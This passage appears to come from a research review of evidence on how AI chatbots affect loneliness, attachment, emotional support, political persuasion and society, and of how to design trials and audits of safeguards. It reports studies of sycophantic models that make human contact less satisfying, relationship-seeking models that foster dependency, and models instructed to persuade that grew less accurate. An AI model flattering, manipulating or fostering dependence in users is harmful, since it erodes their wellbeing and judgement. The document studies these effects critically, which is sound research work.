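The link between heavy use and harm doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm because, as Li and colleagues point out, the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 200 of 1,000 participants go through a breakup in the second week. They start using the chatbot for half an hour a day and finish the month with a loneliness score of 7 out of 10, while the others use it for five minutes a day and score 4. The breakups explain the three-point difference,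 and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove it, because the breakups came later.

To test the effect of heavy use, researchers could randomly encourage some participants to use the chatbot more and others to use it less. Until someone runs such a study, a developer can reasonably treat heavy use as a sign that a person may need help, but can't assume that reducing their use would help them.

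The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine versions had raised loneliness by the same amount, comparing them would not have revealed the increase. The researchers could not have relied on changes over the month either, since loneliness also varies with holidays, seasons and the school year. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about whether using a chatbot is good or bad for people.

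### How strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the model's behaviour much more precisely in a larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal signals to push its replies towards a chosen trait, to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with settings from −1 to +1. The model was cold and formal at −1, while at +1 it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and told users about itself.

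The main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions for four weeks, with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday. It also assigned each person either emotional and personal topics or UK policy debates, and a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm, relationship-seeking models more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. The gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session as participants tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Developers who train models on users' reactions to single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people like a warm model in the long run.

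Attachment changed differently over time. People who used relationship-seeking models felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. The table compares the effect of the model's behaviour with that of the topic, and its first four rows are in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
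|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.06 SD |

The topic of conversation affected users' reliance about three times as much as the model's behaviour did. A safeguard that only made an assistant less friendly might therefore do little for someone who talks to it about their marriage every night.

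Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model neither improved nor worsened emotional health (95% CI −0.05 to +0.05 SD), which rules out all but very small average effects over that period. Social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social contact, didn't change significantly either. The difference between topics was small, and Kirk and colleagues doubt that emotional conversations did direct harm. People who had them for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation, while those who debated policy for a month did slightly better. That comparison is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the daily or single-conversation study.

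Averages can hide a minority of users who do badly. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. They did not diagnose anyone with an addiction. They estimate one extra case of apparent dependency for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Some of this may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending, since sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model.

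Attachment was strongest when relationship-seeking was set to about +0.5 and lower at +1, where the model's behaviour seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of +0.28. If that trend has continued, newer models may be closer to the level that produces the most attachment.

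### Comparisons with life without a chatbot

Comparing versions of a chatbot doesn't show whether people would be better off without one. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), published by the CESifo research network, reports the largest trial to address this question. French adults in the treatment group had at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. In the treatment group, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. Yet participants rated the conversations as pleasant, according to Osmonbekov. As in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, users' approval was a poor guide to how the conversations affected them.

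The three economists had registered the trial, under the title *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, in January 2026, before it began. Their plan predicted that daily conversations might either support people and strengthen their relationships, or encourage them to dwell on their problems and replace human company. The results favour the second pair of predictions. Because the economists had chosen their outcomes in advance, they could not simply pick the worst-looking ones afterwards.

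The trial was planned for 10,000 participants, and Osmonbekov reports that 12,365 took part. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. The size matters because the planned trial could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.06 SD, which would move the average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. A clear statistical result could therefore still mean only a slight change in most people's lives.

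The control group in the French trial did nothing comparable each day, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about personal matters every day. To separate the two, the trial with students included a third group that wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The students who texted the chatbot ended up just as lonely as that group. If the French trial had included a journal group that also became lonelier, less of the increase in loneliness could be attributed to the chatbot. Still, reflecting on one's feelings doesn't obviously lead people to eat dinner alone more often. Fréget suggested to Fortune that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to call someone or go out.

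In a smaller trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and installed a browser extension that blocked 36 services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD, and saw more people in person, with no significant change in time spent working. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. There was no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

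Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Dropout is a concern because 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn $80 for giving up AI and the other group less than $6, which may explain the difference in dropout. Adjusting for dropout gave similar results, but such adjustments can only use what the researchers measured. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better for it. Zhao and colleagues had designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, so someone should repeat it with more people before anyone relies on an estimate of 0.10.

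In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games on a screen. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. People with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had affected their relationships more, for better or worse.

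### Why the results differ

| Study | People and duration | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant differences between versions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | More attachment to warmer models, no change in wellbeing |
| *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* | 296 new students, 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a one-sentence journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
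| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 3 weeks | Word games | No significant overall effect |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 4 weeks | Life as usual | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | Giving up AI for two weeks, not one day | Less loneliness without AI |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from sample size. A trial with 183 people in two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for starting scores. Each pair of groups in the trial with students had a similar limit. Neither trial could have ruled out an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, so finding no significant effect in a small trial is compatible with finding more loneliness in a large one.

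The comparison group explains more, because people who played word games gave up the same ten minutes as people who chatted with Replika, so any harm from losing that time would have affected both groups equally. The French control group spent that time as they normally would. If chatbots do harm mainly by taking the place of other people, trials that use word games as the comparison will miss harm that trials like the French one will detect.

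The effect of dose is less clear. More warmth increased attachment only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of giving up AI did not depend on how many minutes a day people had been using it. The benefit was greater for people who had held an account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. The topic of conversation also seems to matter. The French trial asked for personal conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics than with political ones.

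The participants also differed. First-year students are surrounded by other people who want to make friends, so texting a stranger may help them more than it would help an 80-year-old widower. None of the trials in the table set out to recruit people in a mental-health crisis, and an average across the general public is weak evidence of how AI affects them. The models ranged from an openly available one from 2024 to whatever AI tool each French participant preferred in early 2026. A new model could behave differently enough to change the results, particularly if its developer had deliberately changed how it handles personal conversations.

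The trials suggest that talking to a chatbot can lift people's mood for a while but does not make them less lonely over several weeks. Daily personal conversations may make the average person slightly lonelier. The French result and the trial in which people gave up AI both support this possible increase in loneliness, from opposite directions, though participants in both knew which group they were in.

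### Randomising the safeguard

A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard needs to know whether people do better using its assistant with the safeguard than without it, not whether they would be better off without the assistant. A safeguard may not help even if it targets a real problem. Li and colleagues cite evidence from social media that showing people opposing views can make them more polarised, so an assistant that challenges a lonely user's beliefs might also backfire.

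The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close to a test of this kind, because a developer could use a relationship-avoiding model as a safeguard against dependence. That model reduced attachment but did not improve wellbeing within a month. Among people who chose to say goodbye to their model at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions. A three-week trial led by Lujain Ibrahim, which Li and colleagues describe, tested sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. In the words of its title, sycophantic AI made human interaction feel "more effortful and less satisfying over time". That supports training models to be less sycophantic, although a developer would still have to test the model it planned to release.

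Suppose a developer wants to test a new safeguard against emotional reliance. When a user has a third long late-night conversation in one week, the assistant begins giving shorter replies and asking about friends the user has mentioned. The developer should assign whole accounts, rather than single conversations, to the test and control groups, because a conversation on Monday can affect how the user feels on Thursday.

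It should also wait to assign each account until the user first meets the condition. By the usual statistical conventions, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people to detect an effect of $d$ standard deviations. If the safeguard reduces loneliness by 0.2 SD among those who meet the condition, the developer needs about 390 of them in each group. If only 2% of users ever meet it and the developer assigns everyone at the start, the average effect shrinks to 0.004 SD and each group needs about 980,000 people. To assign users only when they qualify, the developer has to run the same detector in both groups and activate the safeguard in only one.

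Users should agree to take part well before they qualify, since a consent form shown during a late-night conversation would itself interrupt it. Finding 780 people who qualify would take about 39,000 volunteers, or 52,000 if a quarter don't answer the final survey. That is a small number for a company with a billion users, but volunteers may differ from other users, and the most isolated users may be the least willing to join.

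The developer can then compare loneliness, time with other people and reliance on the assistant at the start, after four weeks and after twelve. The comparison has to include people who stop using the assistant. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users score 8 on the loneliness scale and the rest score 4, for an average of 4.4. If half of the loneliest users leave because the safeguard annoys them, the average among those who remain falls to 4.2, even though nobody has become less lonely. Some of those who left may be talking to a competitor's companion app instead. The developer can ask about this in a survey, but its logs record only that they stopped using the assistant.

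Researchers should keep following participants after they switch the safeguard off, as Zhao and colleagues did after letting participants return to AI. If those who had the safeguard are still seeing more of their friends a month later, the safeguard has done more than make the assistant less appealing.

### Ethical limits

Both groups in a safeguard trial should keep access to crisis lines and every other existing protection, so that the trial tests only an addition whose value is uncertain. If the developer plans to release the safeguard to everyone, it can randomly choose who gets it first. Everyone eventually gets it, but the trial can last only as long as the delay is acceptable.

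Effects on rare, severe outcomes are harder to measure. Suppose 1% of eligible users have a mental-health emergency within three months, and the safeguard would reduce that to 0.8%. A trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to detect the difference, and about 70 more people would have an emergency in the group without the safeguard. An independent committee should therefore check the results as they come in and stop the trial early if the answer becomes clear. It has to set stricter thresholds in advance, because checking five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

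Asking for consent only at the start of a study is also not enough. Someone who joins a study of chatbot habits in January may be talking about a divorce by March. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent again during a long study, and protecting conversations so that researchers can analyse them without exposing what individuals said. Telling participants in advance exactly which behaviour will change could spoil the test, so they don't need to know that, but they should know that different people will get different versions and that they can leave at any time.

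Testing on simulated users could avoid some of these risks, and it is a sensible way to weed out obviously bad safeguards. But, as Li and colleagues point out, a simulated user's distress doesn't show that a real person would be distressed. Excluding vulnerable people from trials has a similar drawback, since they are often the people a safeguard is meant to protect. It is better to include them with extra protection, such as regular contact with a clinician in both groups, even though this support may make the safeguard look less useful than it would be for someone without a clinician.

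## Measuring effects on society

A trial can only compare the people who take part in it. It can't detect harm to their friends, or a change that reaches everyone at once. To look for such effects, an evaluator can follow five steps:

1. Name the social outcome, and write down how assistants could change it.
2. Choose an indicator for the outcome and, if possible, for each link in that chain.
3. Include people who do not use AI.
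4. Find a comparison that shows what would have happened otherwise.
5. Decide in advance what would count as a warning, and who would act on it.

### Choosing an outcome and an indicator

A researcher can measure whether voters ask an assistant about a referendum, whether its answers favour one side, whether the voters' opinions shift, and whether the shift lasts until polling day, but not whether assistants "harm democracy" in general. If few voters ask, or if the shift fades before then, even heavily slanted answers will change few votes.

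An indicator that is easy to count can be a poor measure of importance. According to OpenAI's own usage study, under 2% of ChatGPT messages concern companionship or social and emotional issues. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. It found that in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about the change involved emotional engagement, such as grief for a lost companion. Neither figure measures the share of users who suffered harm. Message counts give a request for a recipe the same weight as a personal confession, and complaints come from the users who care most about the change.

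### People who never use an assistant

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal exposure, which is a person's direct use of AI, from ambient exposure, which is AI's effect on people through institutions, media and other people, whether or not they use it themselves. The term "ambient exposure" comes from research on air pollution. For example, a patient who has never used ChatGPT may have a doctor who consults it or an insurer that uses AI to decide claims. The two kinds of exposure need different remedies, because a person can stop using a chatbot but can't opt out of a hospital's triage software.

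A developer's logs record only personal exposure, and only among its own users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data on cigarette buyers alone. People missing from the logs also differ from those in them. In a US survey of 1,163 adults, 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. If employers began screening applications with AI and people without diplomas became more depressed as a result, very little of that change would appear in a chatbot's logs.

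The cheapest way to include non-users is to add questions about AI to the health surveys that governments already run. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes. Ambient exposure is harder to ask about because patients often don't know what software their hospital uses. Researchers would do better to ask hospitals, then compare areas that adopted a system early with those that adopted it late.

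### Why ordinary comparisons fail

Effects that matter to a whole society can be too small for a trial to detect. Suppose that 8.0% of an assistant's 100 million users would be depressed in a given year without it, and 8.2% are depressed with it. That is 200,000 more cases a year. By the usual conventions (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group in a trial would need

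$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.080 \times 0.920 + 0.082 \times 0.918}{(0.082-0.080)^2} \approx 292{,}000$$

people, or roughly 300,000. A trial with 10,000 people in each group, larger than any of the trials of individual wellbeing, would detect the rise only about 8% of the time. The other 92% of the time it would report no significant effect.

Even a trial with 600,000 people could give the wrong answer, for two reasons that Parikh and colleagues describe. One is that people affect one another. If users of the assistant see less of their friends, some friends in the comparison group may become depressed too, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. For example, if depression rises from 8% to 8.2% among users and to 8.1% in the comparison group, the trial records a difference of 0.1 percentage points, half the true effect on users.

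The other reason is that the product changes over time and adapts to each user. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of how people reacted to the loss of that model, covers only the first 48 hours. OpenAI was updating GPT-5 so often, without public documentation, that a study over several weeks would have mixed reactions to different versions.

A comparison group that receives the same updates at the same time solves part of this problem. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a test during which a design platform switched to a newer model. Server errors in the control group fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, a much bigger change than the feature under test produced. With only a before-and-after comparison, evaluators would have credited the feature with that improvement.

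### Natural experiments

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to have chatbots. They can look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that creates comparable groups. The usual analysis is called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{change in the affected group}) - (\text{change in the comparison group}).$$

Suppose a country bars under-18s from companion apps. Over the next year, severe loneliness falls from 20% to 18% among 17-year-olds and from 19% to 18.5% among 18-year-olds. The law's estimated effect is a fall of 1.5 percentage points, which is the 2-point fall among 17-year-olds minus the half-point fall among 18-year-olds, whom the law doesn't cover.

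This comparison is accurate only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed at the same rate in earlier years, and sometimes they did not. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared forums where people look for facts with forums where they look for support from others. The two kinds of forum were already diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates close to the effects under study.

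Government orders make good natural experiments because they take effect on a known date. When Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, *Beyond Code* (2025) compared developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all customers' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared how often other people accepted code changes from Fable 5's users and from developers who had never used it, before, during and after the suspension. The return of access gave researchers a useful check, because a real effect should appear during the suspension and then reverse. The study measured only coding work, but researchers already running a panel survey in June could have used the same three weeks to study loneliness.

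Staged launches work in a similar way. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied the launch of an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada, with Australia as the comparison. The tool changed the language of petitions but not what they achieved, so an evaluator who measured only writing style would have reported a success.

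When the companion service Character.AI went down on 10 June 2025, its Reddit forum received more than 30 times the usual number of posts per hour, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. This is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that using the service had made anyone worse off, since people would also be upset if their phones stopped working.

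The largest study of this kind has the same problem. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 on which a company shut down, altered or restricted an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analyses 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. Comparison with three unrelated forums, including one about films, helped to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes took effect. Several of the increases were larger when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play.

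Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or legal reasons, so some safeguards may themselves cause distress. But the method probably exaggerates how often this happens, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost the companion altogether or there was already evidence that they had reacted badly. The study also measured posts rather than people, so if calm users stay silent and upset users post five times a day, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's mental health has changed much. Two weeks is also too short to show whether users were better off three months later.

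### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

As with failure rates, a company should publish its threshold for acting before it sees the results. A usable rule specifies the indicator, the size of the change that triggers a response, and the response itself. For example, a company might commit to pausing a new voice feature if severe loneliness rises by two percentage points more among the feature's users than among non-users in two surveys in a row.

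The survey has to be large enough for the rule to work. With 2,000 people a year and a depression rate of about 8%, the margin of error on a year-to-year change is about 1.7 percentage points. The rise from 8.0% to 8.2% would fall within that margin, and so would a rise to 9%. With 100,000 people a year, the margin is 0.24 points, which is still larger than the 0.2-point rise.

Public posts are cheaper to collect, and new ones arrive every day. Dai and colleagues built an alarm that compares how often chosen topics appear on the ChatGPT forum with their past frequency. Its statistical test limits the total chance of a false alarm, even with daily checks. In their data, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The alarm would have gone off by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem.

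Dai and colleagues ran the alarm on past data, already knowing which topics had turned out to matter. Someone watching in 2024 would have had to choose those topics from dozens of others. Reddit users also tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the general population. People post about what seems new or upsetting, so a topic can become rarer because it has become normal. An alarm like this is a good reason to start a proper survey, but it can't replace one.

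### Political persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Science* that reports three experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

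In the average condition, agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no such conversation. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, the estimated effect was 15.9 points. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Giving the models personal information made them less than one point more persuasive, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Telling the models to pack in facts and evidence increased persuasion more than any other strategy, but it also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and less accurate. Both versions had the same name, so a developer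 that tested persuasion only at a model's first launch would have missed the change.

These effects are large for a nine-minute conversation, and newer systems are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. But the effect on society also depends on how many people have such conversations. If one voter in 50 had one, and 40% of a 9.4-point shift lasted a month, average agreement across the electorate would rise by less than 0.1 points. If half of voters had one, it would rise by about 1.9 points, enough to matter in a close referendum.

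Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to sit through long, fact-filled arguments outside a paid study. Records of real conversations partly support them. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5% of users' messages on political subjects, which suggests that debating a chatbot is unusual. The finding is less reassuring about slanted answers, because people looking for information are asking for facts, which persuaded participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study most.

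The UK AI Security Institute surveyed nearly 2,500 voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute then ran two randomised trials comparing AI with ordinary web searches. AI and web searches increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost exactly the same amount. The institute notes that other studies have found otherwise.

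The two sets of findings are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade, while the institute measured what happened when people looked things up. A safeguard against persuasion therefore has to deal mainly with whoever writes the model's instructions. The institute's result shows only that AI was no worse than search in its effect on false beliefs. A model could give only true facts and still favour one side. As search engines put AI summaries above their results, a repeat of the trial would also partly compare one AI tool with another.

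Researchers have also begun to test safeguards for people exposed to AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before they talked to a model set up to change their minds, and others saw none. The warning helped protect participants against persuasion, but it may not keep working after many viewings, because people learn to ignore notices they see every day.

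### Emotional support

Two British surveys are the main evidence on how many people turn to AI for comfort, and their headline figures look almost identical.

| | UK AI Security Institute | Enock and Margetts |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 2,028 adults | 2,002 adults, in December 2025 |
| What they reported | Using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | Using AI for personal and emotional support |
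| Share of whom | All participants | People who use AI at least weekly |
| Result | 33% | 31% |

In the institute's survey, 8% used AI in this way weekly and 4% daily. The respondents were the participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of warm and cold models, who answered the questions before the trial began, so the survey and the trial aren't independent evidence about the British public. The sample matched the census on demographics, but people who agree to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month are probably more comfortable with AI than other people are.

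The second survey appears in *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute report. Its 31% applies only to weekly users, who made up about 68% of the sample, so about 21% of all respondents were weekly users who sought emotional support. Even that may be too high for the whole country, because the survey recruited people through an online panel, and 92.7% of them had used a chatbot like ChatGPT at least once. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC found that only 58% of adults had ever used one and 35% did so weekly. If 31% of those weekly users sought emotional support, they would be about 11% of adults, around half the 21% above. A survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, is closer to the Ipsos study, with 59% of adults having used generative AI in the previous three months.

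The wording of questions also affects the results. In the Oxford survey, 20.2% of people said they had used an AI companion at least once. In the institute's survey, no more than 5% had used an app designed for companionship in the past year. Some of that gap comes from the different time periods, but some may also come from people counting ChatGPT as a companion.

A single survey can't show a rising trend, although *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the report, describes one. Enock and Margetts more carefully call their results a baseline for measuring future changes. Measuring those changes would require asking the same questions of a similar sample each year. Having more than one funder would also help, because the AI Security Institute helped to pay for the Oxford survey, ran its own survey,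 and had staff working on the persuasion experiments.

These figures don't show whether the support helped people. A third of adults seek comfort from AI. Millions of them may have found help they couldn't afford elsewhere, or they may have stopped calling their friends. To find out which, researchers could use the next survey to ask both AI users and people who never use AI whom they talked to the last time they were upset.

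### Users who move to another product

Tests of one product can miss harm that a safeguard moves to another product. Suppose an assistant fails in 1% of relevant conversations with teenagers, while a rival app fails in 5%. If the first company bars teenagers, its failures with them fall to zero. But if more than a fifth of those conversations move to the rival app, total failures rise.

When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to earlier research that Do and colleagues describe. Users may also get around a service's restrictions and stay. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, but *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes its enforcement as weak, because a teenager can easily sign up with a false age. The company's figures for teenagers would leave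 out anyone who did.

Some affected users support limits in principle. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, users accepted restrictions on sexual content but objected to losing something that helped them through hard times. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. In 22 of the 30 cases that Do and colleagues collected, however, the company offered no practical help with the change, such as a way to export conversations or a link to mental-health support. Distress was higher on several measures where companies offered no such help.

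An evaluator has to track people instead of accounts to find out where they go after a restriction. Panel members could report every AI app they use before and after it, and some might agree to share their phones' usage records. The evaluator can then count failures across all the apps. Some teenagers will have moved to a worse chatbot, and others may be talking to a parent or a friend.

### One error in millions of decisions

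A product test measures how often a model is wrong, but not whether other systems are wrong about the same people. Suppose a doctor misses a dangerous symptom in 1% of patients, and each patient also sees a second doctor with the same error rate. If the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, both miss the symptom in 100 of every million patients. If both rely on the same model and it always makes the same mistake, the second opinion adds nothing and both miss the symptom in 10,000 of every million, even though the error rate is 1% in either case.

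Safeguards in different products can share blind spots. If several apps use the same classifier to detect suicidal intent, and the classifier doesn't recognise a phrase that teenagers in one city use, those teenagers will get no help from any of the apps. An evaluator can test for this by sending identical conversations to several products and counting how often they fail together. If failures were independent, two products that each fail in 1% of conversations would both fail in about 0.01%. If both actually fail in 0.5%, joint failures are 50 times as common, and a user who switches between the two products has much less protection than would be expected from their separate failure rates.

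Parikh and colleagues point out that a single model update can change the exposure of millions of people. The usual method of comparing one place with another then fails, because the update reaches every place. Governments and aid agencies are exposed too. The World Bank uses AI to estimate poverty where data are scarce, and the estimates influence which areas get support. If the model is wrong about one kind of village, it will repeat the error for every village of that kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* raises a related concern that AI agents reacting to one another's decisions could make financial markets less stable.

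Evidence that shared models make people's ideas more alike is still limited. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) tested whether heavy users of ChatGPT raised a narrower range of ideas after each update to the underlying model. All six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

### Crediting a single safeguard

If loneliness among teenagers falls in the year after a developer introduces break reminders, it is hard to tell whether the reminders caused the fall. Companies seldom change one thing at a time. ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, GPT-4o in May and a new voice mode in July, which is one reason Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim about the rise they found. Schools, laws and rival apps also change during the year. Users switch products and affect their friends, so even non-users are an imperfect comparison.

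Unlike Italy's programmers and Soulmate's users, however, a developer controls its own launches. It can keep the model constant and introduce only the reminders, starting in randomly chosen regions. Researchers can then survey everyone in those regions, including people who don't use the assistant, so that effects on users' friends are included in the result rather than biasing it.

Such a test is possible but demanding. Take a safeguard that lowers depression among users from 8.2% to 8.0%, in regions where half the adults use the assistant. Average depression in a region falls by only 0.1 percentage points. If regional rates also change from year to year for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the developer needs about

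$$\frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.3^2}{0.1^2} \approx 141$$

regions in each group, however many people live in each one. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so this isn't absurd. But the developer would have to delay the safeguard in half of the chosen regions for a year, and it could hardly justify that for a protection it already believed would save lives.

Companies now introduce most safeguards everywhere at once and alongside other changes, so no later analysis can fully separate their effects. A developer can still run a trial to test whether break reminders shorten late-night sessions, and a longer one to test whether users then see more of their friends. If both are true and teenage loneliness falls, the reminders may have contributed. If loneliness rises anyway, they may have prevented a larger rise, or they may have worked on one app while teenagers spent their nights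 on another.

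## Reporting, audits and access for outside researchers

Most figures on how AI assistants behave in live use come from the companies that sell the assistants. These companies decide what to measure, which conversations to include and which results to publish, and each decision can change the conclusion even if no one falsifies a number.

Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI used the subtitle of its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations to announce a large drop in replies that fell short of its "desired behavior". OpenAI had defined that behaviour, selected the conversations and left out the starting rate. Georgetown Law (2025) added that it was unclear how independent the company's clinical advisers were.

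Raicu also quotes a warning from Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. This can mislead readers even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose a developer tracks 20 unrelated measures of safety, and an update changes none of them. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one measure shows a significant improvement is

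$$1-0.975^{20}\approx 40\%.$$

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers are "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves. Developers profit from releasing a product, and they test it only at intervals, although people use it all the time. Their testers are mostly adults with technical jobs, who may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation. "Incapable" is too strong, since OpenAI reported that its own deployment simulation had failed to beat a forecast of no change, but outsiders know this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

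### What outsiders need to see

Outsiders need three kinds of data to check a developer's claims. Usage data cover how many people use an assistant, in which languages, for how long and for what purposes. Application data cover the products that run on a model, along with their instructions, filters and age limits. Incident and impact data cover what went wrong and what happened to the people involved.

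The information about a case is usually split among different organisations. If a 15-year-old becomes suicidal while using a companion app, the model's developer may have the messages, the app's maker may know the user's age, and a hospital may know that the user was admitted. None of the three can tell from its own records how often this happens.

Some of the data may not exist. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9% of small firms did. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may therefore have no data to give researchers.

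### Five ways to get the data

| Route | Who chooses the sample | Covers real users | Can give a failure rate for live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | The developer | Yes | Yes, but outsiders can't check it |
| Donated conversations | The donors | Yes | Only among donors |
| Test accounts | The tester | No | No |
| Confidential audit | The auditor, if the contract allows it | Yes | Yes |
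| Government testing | The government | Usually not | Usually not |

Published statistics are the easiest to obtain. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, adapted from an essay by Adler, calls on OpenAI to report regularly on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data regularly. In October 2025, Platformer hoped OpenAI would release updated figures within six months or a year, but the company doesn't appear to have done so.

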